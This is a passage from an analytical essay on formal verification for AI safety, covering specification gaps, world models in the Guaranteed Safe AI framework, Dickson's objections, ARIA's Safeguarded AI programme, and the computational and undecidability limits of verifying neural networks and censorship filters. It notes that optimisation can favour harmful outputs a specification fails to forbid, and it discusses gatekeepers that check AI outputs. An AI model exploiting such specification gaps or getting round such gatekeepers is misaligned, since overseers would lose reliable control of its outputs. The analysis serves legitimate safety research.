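The result depends on the assumption that harmful drafts are more popular than others, since selecting by rating wouldn't otherwise favour them. Gaps in a specification are therefore most dangerous where the rule forbids something that would raise the system's score. The score can also be the specification itself, as with the learned barrier functions, whose corrections pushed images towards higher safety scores without necessarily making them safer.

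A proof that the chatbot never produces an answer the formula forbids doesn't remove this problem, because optimisation can still find harmful answers that the formula allows. The pharmacy could keep a second specification out of training and selection and use it only for the final check. This would help at first, but if developers kept adjusting the chatbot until it passed, they would gradually be optimising for the second specification too.

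### REACT and the rover

People who can't read a formula can often tell whether a particular sequence of events is acceptable. REACT, the part of Mavridou and colleagues' NASA proposal that deals with requirements, uses this ability. Its example is the rover that must keep moving once it is on a path and reach a traffic cone. The procedure has four main steps:

1. A language model rewrites the requirement as several candidates in restricted English, whose grammar gives each sentence only one meaning.
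2. A formal tool finds sequences of events on which the candidates differ, and the user accepts or rejects each sequence.
3. Another tool translates the remaining candidate into temporal logic.
4. The system checks the formula for conflicts with other requirements and generates test cases from it.

For the rover, the candidates might include these three:

- A: whenever the rover is on a path, it later reaches a cone.
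- B: whenever the rover is on a path, it stays on the path until it reaches a cone.
- C: after the rover first enters a path, it reaches a cone at least once.

In each of them, being at a cone already counts as reaching it. To separate A from B, a solver looks for a sequence that satisfies A and violates B. Two sequences are enough to separate all three:

| Sequence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
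| On path, off path, at cone | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| On path, at cone on path, on path with no cone, end | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

A user who accepts the first sequence and rejects the second is left with A. The method also works for longer lists. A well-chosen sequence can eliminate about half the candidates, so sixteen candidates could take as few as four questions.

The method can still select the wrong requirement if the right one isn't on the list. Mavridou and colleagues explain that the requirement applies when the rover "enters and maintains" the state of being on the path. This could mean that the requirement stops applying if the rover leaves the path. A user who has this reading in mind would give the same two answers and also end up with A. A sequence in which the rover enters the path, leaves it and stops would reveal the mistake. But A, B and C all forbid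 that sequence, so showing it would not help the tool choose among them.

REACT is still a research idea, and its designers have not yet measured how often users end up with the requirement they intended.

### Other ways to find mistakes

A language model can translate a formula back into plain English without seeing the original requirement. For the version with "eventually", it should write that a pharmacist must approve a high dose then or later, and someone at the pharmacy might notice the word "later". But the model may describe what a sensible pharmacy probably wanted instead of what the formula requires. This risk is greater if the same model wrote the formula. Rosa and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as both writer and critic in their main experiments. Restricted English reduces the risk because its meaning is fixed. Neither approach reveals the missing cold remedy, since a faithful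 translation of the formula reads just like the original sentence.

Trivially true rules are easier to find automatically. The engineer replaces the "then" part with something impossible:

always (daily_dose > 4000 → false)

If the verifier can still prove this, the "if" part never occurs. Someone has to review each such result, because sometimes that is what we want. For example, a rule about how to handle leaked records would ideally hold because no records ever leak.

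The pharmacy can also collect examples of bad behaviour and check that the specification rejects them. An unapproved recommendation of 12 grams exposes the mistake with milligrams, and a recommendation approved afterwards exposes the mistake with "eventually". The tablets with the cold remedy expose the missing case, but only if someone thinks of including them. Reports of real accidents are useful because they contain combinations that nobody anticipated. The collection also needs examples of good behaviour, to catch a specification that rejects correct results, as Claude's formula for the longest string did.

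Specifying the whole system can close some gaps without listing them. The pharmacy could limit the total paracetamol a customer would take in a day by following all the chatbot's advice, instead of limiting each product. This limit would cover cold remedies and any product the pharmacy stocks later, provided its database lists the ingredients.

Language models seem to be worse at writing such broad specifications than narrow ones. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan's literature review, *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, finds that tools do better with small assertions about one part of a program than with complete contracts. It cites 89 percent correctness for one tool that writes assertions about hardware designs and just over 50 percent for one that writes helper assertions in Dafny. Complete contracts for Java programs often failed verification even when they looked right to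 a reader. These figures come from different tasks, so they indicate a tendency at most. If the tendency is real, language models are least helpful for writing broad specifications, which matter most for safety.

Human experts can check every formula, as Beg and colleagues did in their experiments, but this is slow. The 164 human specifications for COINS took several person-weeks, even though the functions are short programming exercises. Yang and colleagues still don't claim that all of them are correct, and warn that experts can overlook subtle errors. Since few people know both logic and medicines, a pharmacist and an engineer would probably find more mistakes by discussing concrete cases than by reading the formula separately.

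None of these methods can find the correct boundary of "harm", because people disagree about where it lies. The pharmacy could instead list the kinds of answer that all its pharmacists consider acceptable, let the chatbot give only those, and pass every other question to a person. A verifier could check this rule if the list were precise enough. Under this rule, the customer with the cancer medicine would speak to a pharmacist, which is probably best for her. But if the pharmacists agreed on very little, the chatbot would rarely answer.

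### Has the hard part only moved?

Critics of formal verification argue that it moves the hard part from the model to the specification. Dantas and colleagues, who are sympathetic to formal methods, concede much of this. They regard the specification, rather than the verifier's power, as the main limit on what anyone can prove about an agent. If the formula is wrong, a checker can report no violations for an unsafe plan and falsely reassure its users.

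*Generative AI for Specifications*, a post by the formal methods company Galois, calls specification "a fundamentally human activity" because it begins with the question of what people want a system to do. The requirements are often contradictory, unclear or unwritten. Galois expects language models to help by proposing candidate specifications and asking questions, while a human designer makes the choices. On this view, the pharmacy still has to decide which advice is harmful and then record the decision in a notation that few of its staff can read.

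Advocates reply, much as Wadhwa and colleagues did about oracles, that other safety methods also need a target. People who rate answers for training apply some idea of harm, and often much of it is never written down. A written specification lets others find mistakes in it. When the pharmacy learns about cold remedies, it can correct the formula, rerun the proof and know that the correction applies to every answer the proof covers. If it relied on raters, it would have to retrain them, retrain the model and test whether the change had worked. Writing requirements formally can also expose contradictions early, as it did with the shop's address rule.

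The advocates' argument is convincing for the paracetamol limit, because an outsider can read the rule and a pharmacist can check it. It is much weaker for a learned judge, because nobody can tell from its parameters that the cold remedy is missing, and correcting it means retraining and retesting, as with the raters' model.

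## World models and the consequences of an output

The pharmacy's limit of 4 grams of paracetamol a day is a rule about text, so a program can check it by reading the chatbot's answer. The limit is meant to prevent liver damage, which happens in a customer's body after the conversation ends. One gram every six hours keeps to the limit and suits most adults, but it could injure a customer with liver disease. The chatbot could give both customers the same answer, so the text alone doesn't show whether the answer is safe.

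To prove that the advice injures nobody, a verifier needs a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's outputs change its environment. The second premise of the safety argument is that this description is accurate enough. Engineers have good world models for some machines, such as the equations of motion and the limit on the wind used in the proofs about quadcopters. A customer's body and what she will do with the advice are much harder to describe.

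### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose world models as a foundation for AI safety. They argue that testing cannot justify enough confidence in systems that could do great harm, because testers miss failures and conditions change after deployment. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

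Their definition has three components, which apply to a policy π, the rule by which an AI system chooses actions from what it has observed so far:

- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the system's next observation.
- The safety specification φ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody is injured.
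- The verifier V computes φ(π, m), or a range that contains it.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies in a permitted range, which the pharmacy might set at 0.999999 to 1. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification should reflect the risks a society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. They also say the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Covering them all is hard. If the model leaves out alcohol, the verifier's proof may hold only for customers who don't drink.

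The definition also allows estimates that are sure to approach the true value only as computing time grows without limit. An engineer who stops such a computation after a week doesn't know how far off the estimate is, so "guaranteed" is somewhat too strong a word for this case.

### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. This table gives their levels for world models, with examples for the pharmacy.

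| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | A chatbot trained on past conversations |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts patients' outcomes |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | A network that proposes equations for how the body absorbs drugs |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Equations that pharmacologists have checked |
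| 4 | Models with a proof that they follow soundly from physical laws | Equations derived from the physics of liver cells |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | "The answer never names a drug" |

A rule about text can reach Level 5, the top level, because it can hold whatever the world is like. The shop's delivery grammar, which does not allow an address, is one such rule. "No customer suffers liver damage" cannot reach Level 5, because in some possible worlds a customer takes an overdose whatever the chatbot says. The level a project can reach therefore depends on its requirement as well as on the engineers' skill.

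The paper applies its own scale loosely. It places models that engineers write by hand, such as an epidemic simulator, at Level 4 or 5. Nobody has derived such a simulator from the laws of physics, so it seems to belong at Level 3 at most.

The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7:

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | |
| 1 | People's intuitive judgements | Raters who score answers |
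| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | The shop's language-model judge |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | No refund before an identity check |
| 4 | Logic with neural networks for some concepts | The rover formula that relies on CLIP |
| 5 | Parts that AI writes and people audit | |
| 6 | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | |
| 7 | Everything people might want in every context | |

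Dalrymple and colleagues sort verifiers into levels from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 3 are increasingly systematic tests. At Levels 4 and 5, a program searches for failures by adjusting the inputs based on the system's behavior. Levels 6 and 7 would cover every input if they ran forever, and Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered at any moment. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and Level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read. They consider Level 8 the minimum for strong guarantees. They don't think people need to read a formal proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it.

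A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low one on another. BEAVER computes sound bounds, which puts it at Level 9, but in its privacy test it checks answers against a list of email addresses. It has no model of what a reader might do with an address.

### Sound abstraction

No verifier can track every molecule in a customer's body, so the world model has to leave out detail. This simplified model is a sound abstraction if, whenever the real system can move from one state to another, the model allows a move between the corresponding simplified states. The model may also allow moves that the real system never makes.

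Suppose a customer takes 1 gram of paracetamol every six hours, and the body removes at least half of what it contains between doses. If x is the number of grams in the body just after one dose, the amount just after the next is at most x/2 + 1. The engineers replace exact amounts with three states:

| State | Amount after a dose | Possible states after the next dose |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to 2 grams | Low |
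| Raised | Over 2 and up to 4 grams | Low or raised |
| Dangerous | Over 4 grams | Any |

The first dose puts the customer in the low state, and the only move from there leads back to it, so the amount never becomes dangerous, however long she takes the medicine. This short proof covers infinitely many amounts and rates of removal. If the engineers had listed only "low" as the state after "raised", the model would be unsound, because a body containing 3.6 grams could contain 2.8 grams after the next dose.

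Now suppose another customer's liver is so damaged that her body removes only a fifth of the drug between doses. She has 1 gram in her body after the first dose, 1.8 after the second and 2.44 after the third, and the amount exceeds 4 grams after the eighth. The proof is valid, but its assumption about the liver is false for her.

The engineers could widen the model to include her by assuming that every customer's body removes at least a fifth. The model would then allow the amount to rise above 4 grams, and the verifier would reject the advice for everyone, including the healthy customers it suits. A better solution would be for the chatbot to ask about liver disease, but the proof would then have to assume that customers know whether they have it and answer truthfully.

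At Level 4, the engineers would have to derive the figure of one half from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues credit this idea to two of their co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who proposed it in 2023 in *Provably Safe Systems*. Verifying a model of a whole system directly against physics would take an immense amount of computation, so the plan is to build up in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Each layer would need its own proof of soundness. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells are like, which scientists have to learn from observation.

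### People who cannot be predicted

Customers don't always follow advice. Suppose the risk of liver damage is one in a million for customers who follow it and one in a hundred for those who double their doses. If one customer in 1,000 doubles the dose, the average risk is about 11 in a million. But the estimate of one in 1,000 may be wrong, and the true fraction may change when the pharmacy attracts different customers.

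Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to avoid such figures. The world model lists a set H of possible behaviours without saying how likely each one is, and the verifier has to prove the requirement for all of them:

P(injury | advice, h) ≤ ε for every behaviour h in H

The world model in the formal definition returns a set of distributions to represent uncertainty without known probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. In the example, the bound is now one in a hundred, far worse than 11 in a million, but it remains valid if every customer doubles her doses.

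The engineers still have to choose H. If H includes a customer who swallows the whole packet whatever the chatbot says, no advice can meet the requirement. They could leave her out, which assumes that people don't behave this way, or count only injuries that different advice would have prevented. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm similar to the second option, but call it only a starting point.

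Sets of behaviours are most useful where a system gives people few options. If a customer could respond only by pressing one of three buttons, the verifier could check every sequence of presses without knowing anything about her mind. But her options for using the tablets at home are not limited in this way.

### How errors add up

Critics often object that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a proof can take the model's errors into account, and they give a simple formula. Suppose a verifier has proved that a system obeys its specification for n steps according to the world model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The system then obeys the specification in reality with a probability of at least:

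(1 − ε)ⁿ

| Error per step | 10 steps | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.0% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 0.00001 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 37% |
| 0.000001 | 99.999% | 99.9% | 90% |

A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time guarantees only a 37 percent chance of being right at every one of 1,000 steps. With an error rate of one in a million, the guarantee rises to 99.9 percent. But an agent that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps in a year, which lowers the guarantee to 59 percent even at that error rate.

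The formula assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, whatever happened in earlier steps. A limit on the average rate is not enough. If a model makes exactly one mistake in every run of 1,000 steps, at a random step, the chance of an error at any given step is 0.001. The formula would suggest that 37 percent of runs contain no mistake, but in fact none do. If engineers know only the average rate, they can guarantee only that the chance of a run without errors is at least 1 − nε, which is zero in this example.

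In another respect, the formula is conservative, because it counts every error as a safety failure. A model of the drone's surroundings may misjudge the wind many times without causing a collision, so the true probability of safety could be much higher than the table indicates.

Someone also has to measure ε. As with the shop's leaks, confirming a rate below one in a million would take about three million observations without an error, all made under conditions like those the system will meet. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves advise assuming that conditions will change, partly because powerful AI creates situations nobody has seen before.

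Optimisation makes this worse, as it did when the pharmacy sent its highest-rated drafts. If a map shows a bridge that no longer exists, the shortest route may well cross it. Similarly, a world model's error rate can be much higher on the plans a planner chooses than on ordinary observations.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup if observations contradict the model. If the monitor caught 99 percent of errors in time, an ε of 0.001 would effectively fall to 0.00001, and the guarantee over 1,000 steps would rise from 37 to 99 percent. They also suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before each renewal. This shortens each proof, but 100 runs of ten steps contain as many steps as one run of 1,000, so the total risk falls only if the checks between runs find errors.

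### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs will not provide strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term. He directs the criticism at Dalrymple and colleagues and at Tegmark and Omohundro.

Dickson first points out that proofs concern symbols. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software of NASA's Perseverance rover would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the rover would land. He cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent. He adds that self-driving cars also rely on approximate models of the road, and that nobody sells one with a proof that it won't crash.

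He next objects that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person, he argues, would require scientists to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which it chose because it was unusually simple. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a chatbot's developers don't know who will read an answer or where it will be posted.

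Dickson's third objection is that nobody can measure the starting point that even a perfect model needs. Scientists at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes. One of the researchers thought such a map was unlikely in the next few decades.

Dickson sets a high standard by asking for exact simulation. A sound abstraction can leave out most of the detail, as the three states for paracetamol leave out individual cells. The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts bounds on probability as well as absolute proofs. But someone has to establish that an abstraction is sound, and Dickson's objections apply fully to that step. The assumption that a body removes half the drug in six hours comes from measuring patients, and a proof can't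 guarantee that it holds for the next patient.

### The DNA synthesis machine

DNA synthesis machines, which make DNA molecules from sequences that customers submit, are the main test case in this dispute. An AI system could help someone design a dangerous sequence, so the question is whether engineers could build a machine that provably will not make it.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI "bioengineering agent" that would verify, for any given sequence, whether the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. Its world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease. They also make a different proposal: machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". They count this among the easier tasks because it doesn't need a complex specification or world model.

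Dickson's criticism holds for the first proposal. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is harsher in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so they can't yet write a model that predicts the effects of an arbitrary new sequence. A very cautious model would be easier to write, but it would probably also reject most useful sequences.

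A commenter on Dickson's post objected that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the one at issue, and pointed to the passage about certain pathogens. Omohundro, also replying in the comments, said that deciding which sequences are safe was not the kind of task he and Tegmark had in mind. He proposed that the machine make a sequence only if a regulator or a committee of experts had digitally signed it. Secure hardware would check the signature and would erase its own secret keys if tampered with.

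The defence is fair to Omohundro, but it doesn't rescue the more ambitious example in the paper, which he co-wrote. The narrow version also changes what the proof is about:

| Claim | What the proof must describe | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| The machine never makes a harmful sequence | Biology, and how people might use the product | The definition of harm |
| The machine never makes a listed sequence | The machine and the list | Finding every sequence that belongs on the list |
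| The machine makes only signed sequences | The machine and its cryptography | Judging each sequence before signing it |

A machine that refuses listed sequences has the same weakness as the shop's list of forbidden addresses, because it will accept a new, unlisted pathogen. A machine that requires signatures won't make an unfamiliar sequence until someone approves it, much as the shop's stricter refund rule blocks a new tool. The proof would ensure that nobody bypasses the reviewers, though they can still make mistakes.

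The narrow claims still need a model of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof based on physics that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Larger systems would be built from these parts, and their proofs would rely on those of the parts. Omohundro's favourite argument for basing proofs on physics is Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips. In the usual digital model, reading one memory cell doesn't affect its neighbours, but in a real chip, very frequent reading can change nearby bits. Attackers have used this to steal secret keys. A proof that relied on the digital model would not have stopped them, because the model was an unsound abstraction of the chip.

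### Can a model be good enough?

Omohundro answers the objection that science lacks complete rules by arguing that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has models that rest on them. Another commenter doubts that anyone could connect those models to the fundamental laws. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and check them against experiments. The commenter thinks a physicist who knew only the fundamental theory could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. Both could be right, since the laws may be complete even if nobody can carry out the derivations that a Level 4 model requires.

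*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives two further replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. The first is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a safety proof has to cover every way the system might cause harm, while an attacker needs to predict only the parts of the world that matter to one plan and can correct mistakes along the way. The attacker's knowledge might also be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can audit.

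The other reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. If nobody can build an accurate enough model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue, then presumably nobody can ensure safety by any method. They are right that testing also involves assumptions; a clinical trial, for example, assumes that future patients will resemble those in the trial. But researchers can run the trial without modeling how the drug works, because they can observe its effects on patients directly. For many medicines, a trial is possible when an accurate model is not. The comparison is less helpful for a disaster that can happen only once, since nobody can run a trial of it.

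World models have been good enough in some restricted settings. One commenter cited ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for pilots that researchers had partly verified by 2015. Another replied that the proof assumed aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical faults, and that the researchers used simulations to examine other problems. An aircraft in flight can manoeuvre in only a few ways, and its motion follows well-known equations. Experts can also list the assumptions and check how often those assumptions fail, which they can't yet do for a new virus or a political rumour.

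### ARIA's change of course

ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, has tried to put these ideas into practice. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 with David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, as director. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, the original plan was for researchers to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as managing energy grids, under mathematical guarantees. This would help persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper", which would let an output take effect only after it passed a formal check.

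The plan had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning to train AI systems to use them, and applications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled the next phase of the machine-learning part. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the required abilities without ARIA's help. He had already concluded that the agency would probably not choose any of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million intended for this work to the tools.

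ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the aim had been to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general chat interface. The agency says that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get an equally capable model without one. Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, took over as director.

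Ammann's thesis adds a political reason. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to attacks and accidents, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. One precedent is HACMS, a programme from the American defence agency DARPA, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. In June 2026, ARIA was inviting proposals, due by 1 July, from teams that would build and verify security-critical components and from others that would attack them.

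ARIA's stated reasons do not include a failed attempt by its researchers to build world models. Existing projects on physical systems continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models from the interviews. Ammann still wants to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. For scientific models of climate or epidemics, however, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof would then show that the parts of a model agree with one another, which is possible even if the model is wrong about the world.

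The programme's move to cybersecurity nevertheless makes the second premise easier to satisfy. Nobody can predict what an attacker will think of, but an attacker outside a firewall can affect it only by sending data. Engineers can therefore let H contain every possible sequence of bytes and prove that none of them gets a forbidden message through. The proof covers every attacker who comes through the network, including an AI system cleverer than the engineers, but not one who phones an employee and persuades them to switch the firewall off.

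## Size, undecidability and change after deployment

A firewall suits formal proof partly because it is a fairly small program that its owners can leave unchanged for years. Language models are enormous, which puts in doubt the third premise of the safety argument, that someone can carry out the proof. Companies also replace them often, so the fourth premise, that the deployed system is the verified one, may not stay true.

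Discussions of the third premise often mix up three obstacles. A proof about a large network may need too much computation. A model can give an enormous number of different responses. And some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly. A method that overcomes one obstacle may not help with the others.

### The cost of checking a network

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, presents a verifier for networks of ReLUs, units that output max(0, v) for an input v. It also proves that verifying such networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists.

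The usual way to prove this is to turn 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into a network. The puzzle lists clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the solver has to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. The network can work like this:

1. Each letter is an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. For the clause above, the sum s = A + B + (1 − C) counts the parts that are true. A ReLU computes max(0, 1 − s), which is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it doesn't.
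3. The first output is 1 minus the total of these ReLUs, so it equals 1 only if every clause holds.
4. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, two more ReLUs per letter compute max(0, A) − max(0, 2A − 1). This is 0 if A is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The second output adds these values up.

Suppose a verifier has to prove that no input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0. Any counterexample solves the puzzle, and a proof shows that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

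Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a proof that none exists may be extremely long.

The result concerns the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), much of the computation comes from splitting each ReLU into two cases. *Reluplex* delays these splits as long as possible, which let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. It was tested on ACAS Xu, 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations of cases. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition for neural-network verifiers allowed 116 seconds per check.

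Such speeds are possible because many ReLUs stay on the same side of zero for every input in the range, so the verifier doesn't have to split them. One set of test problems in the competition, Relusplitter, uses networks rewritten so that fewer ReLUs are stable in this way, though each network still computes the same function. The rewritten networks are harder to verify, so the difficulty depends on how a network represents a function as well as on the function itself.

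### The largest networks in the competition

According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Entrants had to check, in 18 cases, whether small changes to an image could alter its classification. Some cases allowed changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image.

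The transformers that took a whole image as input had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters in two or three layers, and they classified about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The team that supplied them had also replaced one of the transformer's standard components with a simpler one. Entrants had to prove that the answer stayed the same when each colour value changed by at most 1/255. Some larger networks, with up to 68 million parameters, combined an image generator with a second network that evaluated its images, and a few of these contained transformers. But the larger networks had only five inputs, which makes splitting the input range take far less computation.

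The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track by proof or counterexample. It scored 2,344 points across 24 benchmarks worth at most 100 points each, so it must have scored at least 44 on every benchmark. It therefore settled some of the questions about VGGNet16 and some about the small transformers. The transformer results were probably proofs, because the team that supplied those questions had mostly removed images for which a search could find a counterexample.

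The smallest language model in the experiments with BEAVER has four billion parameters, about 29 times as many as VGGNet16 and over 50,000 times as many as these transformers. The largest benchmark sizes were the same a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Participants propose the benchmarks and vote on them, so the sizes are only a rough guide to what the tools can do, but the gap is far too large for this selection process to explain.

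Verification can take too long even for networks trained to make it easy. Before the competition, one of its organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, and 2,994 remained unsettled. Widening one classifier raised its number of unsettled questions from 658 to 1,433 out of 10,000. Widening another made almost no difference, so parameter count alone doesn't predict how hard a classifier is to verify.

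### Counting the responses

The number of possible responses has nothing to do with the size of the network. Take a very small model with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c. It can write 3 responses of one token, 9 of two and 3ⁿ of n. If a computer could judge a million responses per second, checking them all would take this long:

| Length in tokens | Responses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.06 seconds |
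| 20 | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |
| 30 | 206 trillion | 6.5 years |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 385,000 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could check responses only six tokens longer in the same time. With a realistic vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are 22.5 billion possible two-token responses and more than 10¹⁶⁵ possible 32-token responses.

A proof doesn't always have to check responses one by one. Suppose the small model writes c with probability 0.01 at each step, whatever came before, and the constraint forbids c. The probability that a 30-token response obeys the constraint is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. This calculation covers all 206 trillion responses at once. If each probability depended only on the previous token, the calculation would be longer but still easy.

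In a language model, each token's probability can depend on all the preceding text, and nobody knows a general shortcut for adding up the probabilities of every response that meets a constraint. BEAVER checks the most likely responses first, so its bounds on this total are loose when a model has many ways to word an answer. A grammar mask doesn't need the total, because it only decides which tokens are allowed next.

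### What Rice's theorem rules out

Undecidability would remain a problem even with unlimited computing power. Suppose the online shop's assistant also writes programs for the staff, and the shop wants a filter that rejects exactly those that would delete the customer database. If such a filter existed, someone could take any program P and write a new one that runs P in isolation, where it can't touch the database, and then deletes the database. The new program deletes the database only if P finishes. The filter could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

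Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs do, except properties that all programs have or none has. It doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, so a filter can decide whether a program contains the word "delete". But a program can delete data without containing that word.

Glukhov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, apply the theorem to filters for language models. They consider "semantic censorship", which allows or forbids text according to its meaning. The text can describe a program, so the filter would have to decide what arbitrary programs do. They conclude that no filter on inputs or outputs can reliably detect impermissible programs.

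No safety filter can reliably tell whether a program is harmless, if "reliably" means giving the right answer for every program. Rice's theorem rules that out, but it allows a filter that is sound and incomplete. Such a filter rejects every program it can't prove harmless, so it can be useful even though it also rejects some harmless programs.

The shop can also restrict the programs. If it stops each program after ten seconds, it can first run the program for that long on a copy of the database and check whether anything disappears. If the shop limits the assistant to a language without open-ended loops, every program finishes, and many questions about its behaviour become decidable. The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs, so engineers may still be able to prove something about a particular one.

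A language model with a limit on the length of its prompts and responses is a bounded system. It performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, with numbers of limited precision. In principle, a computer could list every prompt and response and have an oracle judge them all. Whether such a model satisfies a safety constraint is therefore decidable, and the obstacles are the number of responses and the computation needed to check them. For ordinary text such as advice about medicines, undecidability is rarely the main problem, because people first have to agree on what counts as harmful.

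The cautious approach can work well in conventional program verifiers. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, compared such verifiers with language models on 2,786 tasks that involve memory errors in C programs. In their system, a language model summarises each function in English and uses the summaries to judge the functions that call it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system gave a verdict on every task, but 358 verdicts (13 percent) were wrong. CPAchecker, a conventional verifier, made no errors, but it returned "unknown" for 247 tasks. The paper defines its types of error inconsistently, so it is hard to tell how many unsafe programs the language model passed as safe. Li and Song conclude that language models cannot yet serve as sound verifiers on their own.

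### Abstractions and verified parts

Verifiers can reduce the computation needed by reasoning about an abstraction of the network. Interval arithmetic is a crude abstraction because it ignores links between values. Several tools in the competition use zonotopes, which track these links. If a and b are copies of an input between 0 and 1, a zonotope represents both as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Subtracting one from the other cancels e and leaves exactly 0.

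ReLUs make verification harder. If a ReLU's input v could be either positive or negative, a zonotope can't represent max(0, v) exactly, so the verifier adds a new unknown to cover the error. A large network adds many of these unknowns, and the bounds widen from layer to layer. Transformers also multiply uncertain numbers together, which widens the bounds further. The developers of one entrant, NeuralSAT, are working on an abstraction for large GPT models, but the competition included no language models.

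Composition is the standard way to verify large programs. Engineers give each function a contract and prove that the function meets it, assuming that the functions it calls meet theirs. A program of a thousand functions then needs a thousand fairly small proofs. A neural network has no such contracts between its layers, because training adjusts all the layers together and nobody specifies what each layer's output must guarantee for the next.

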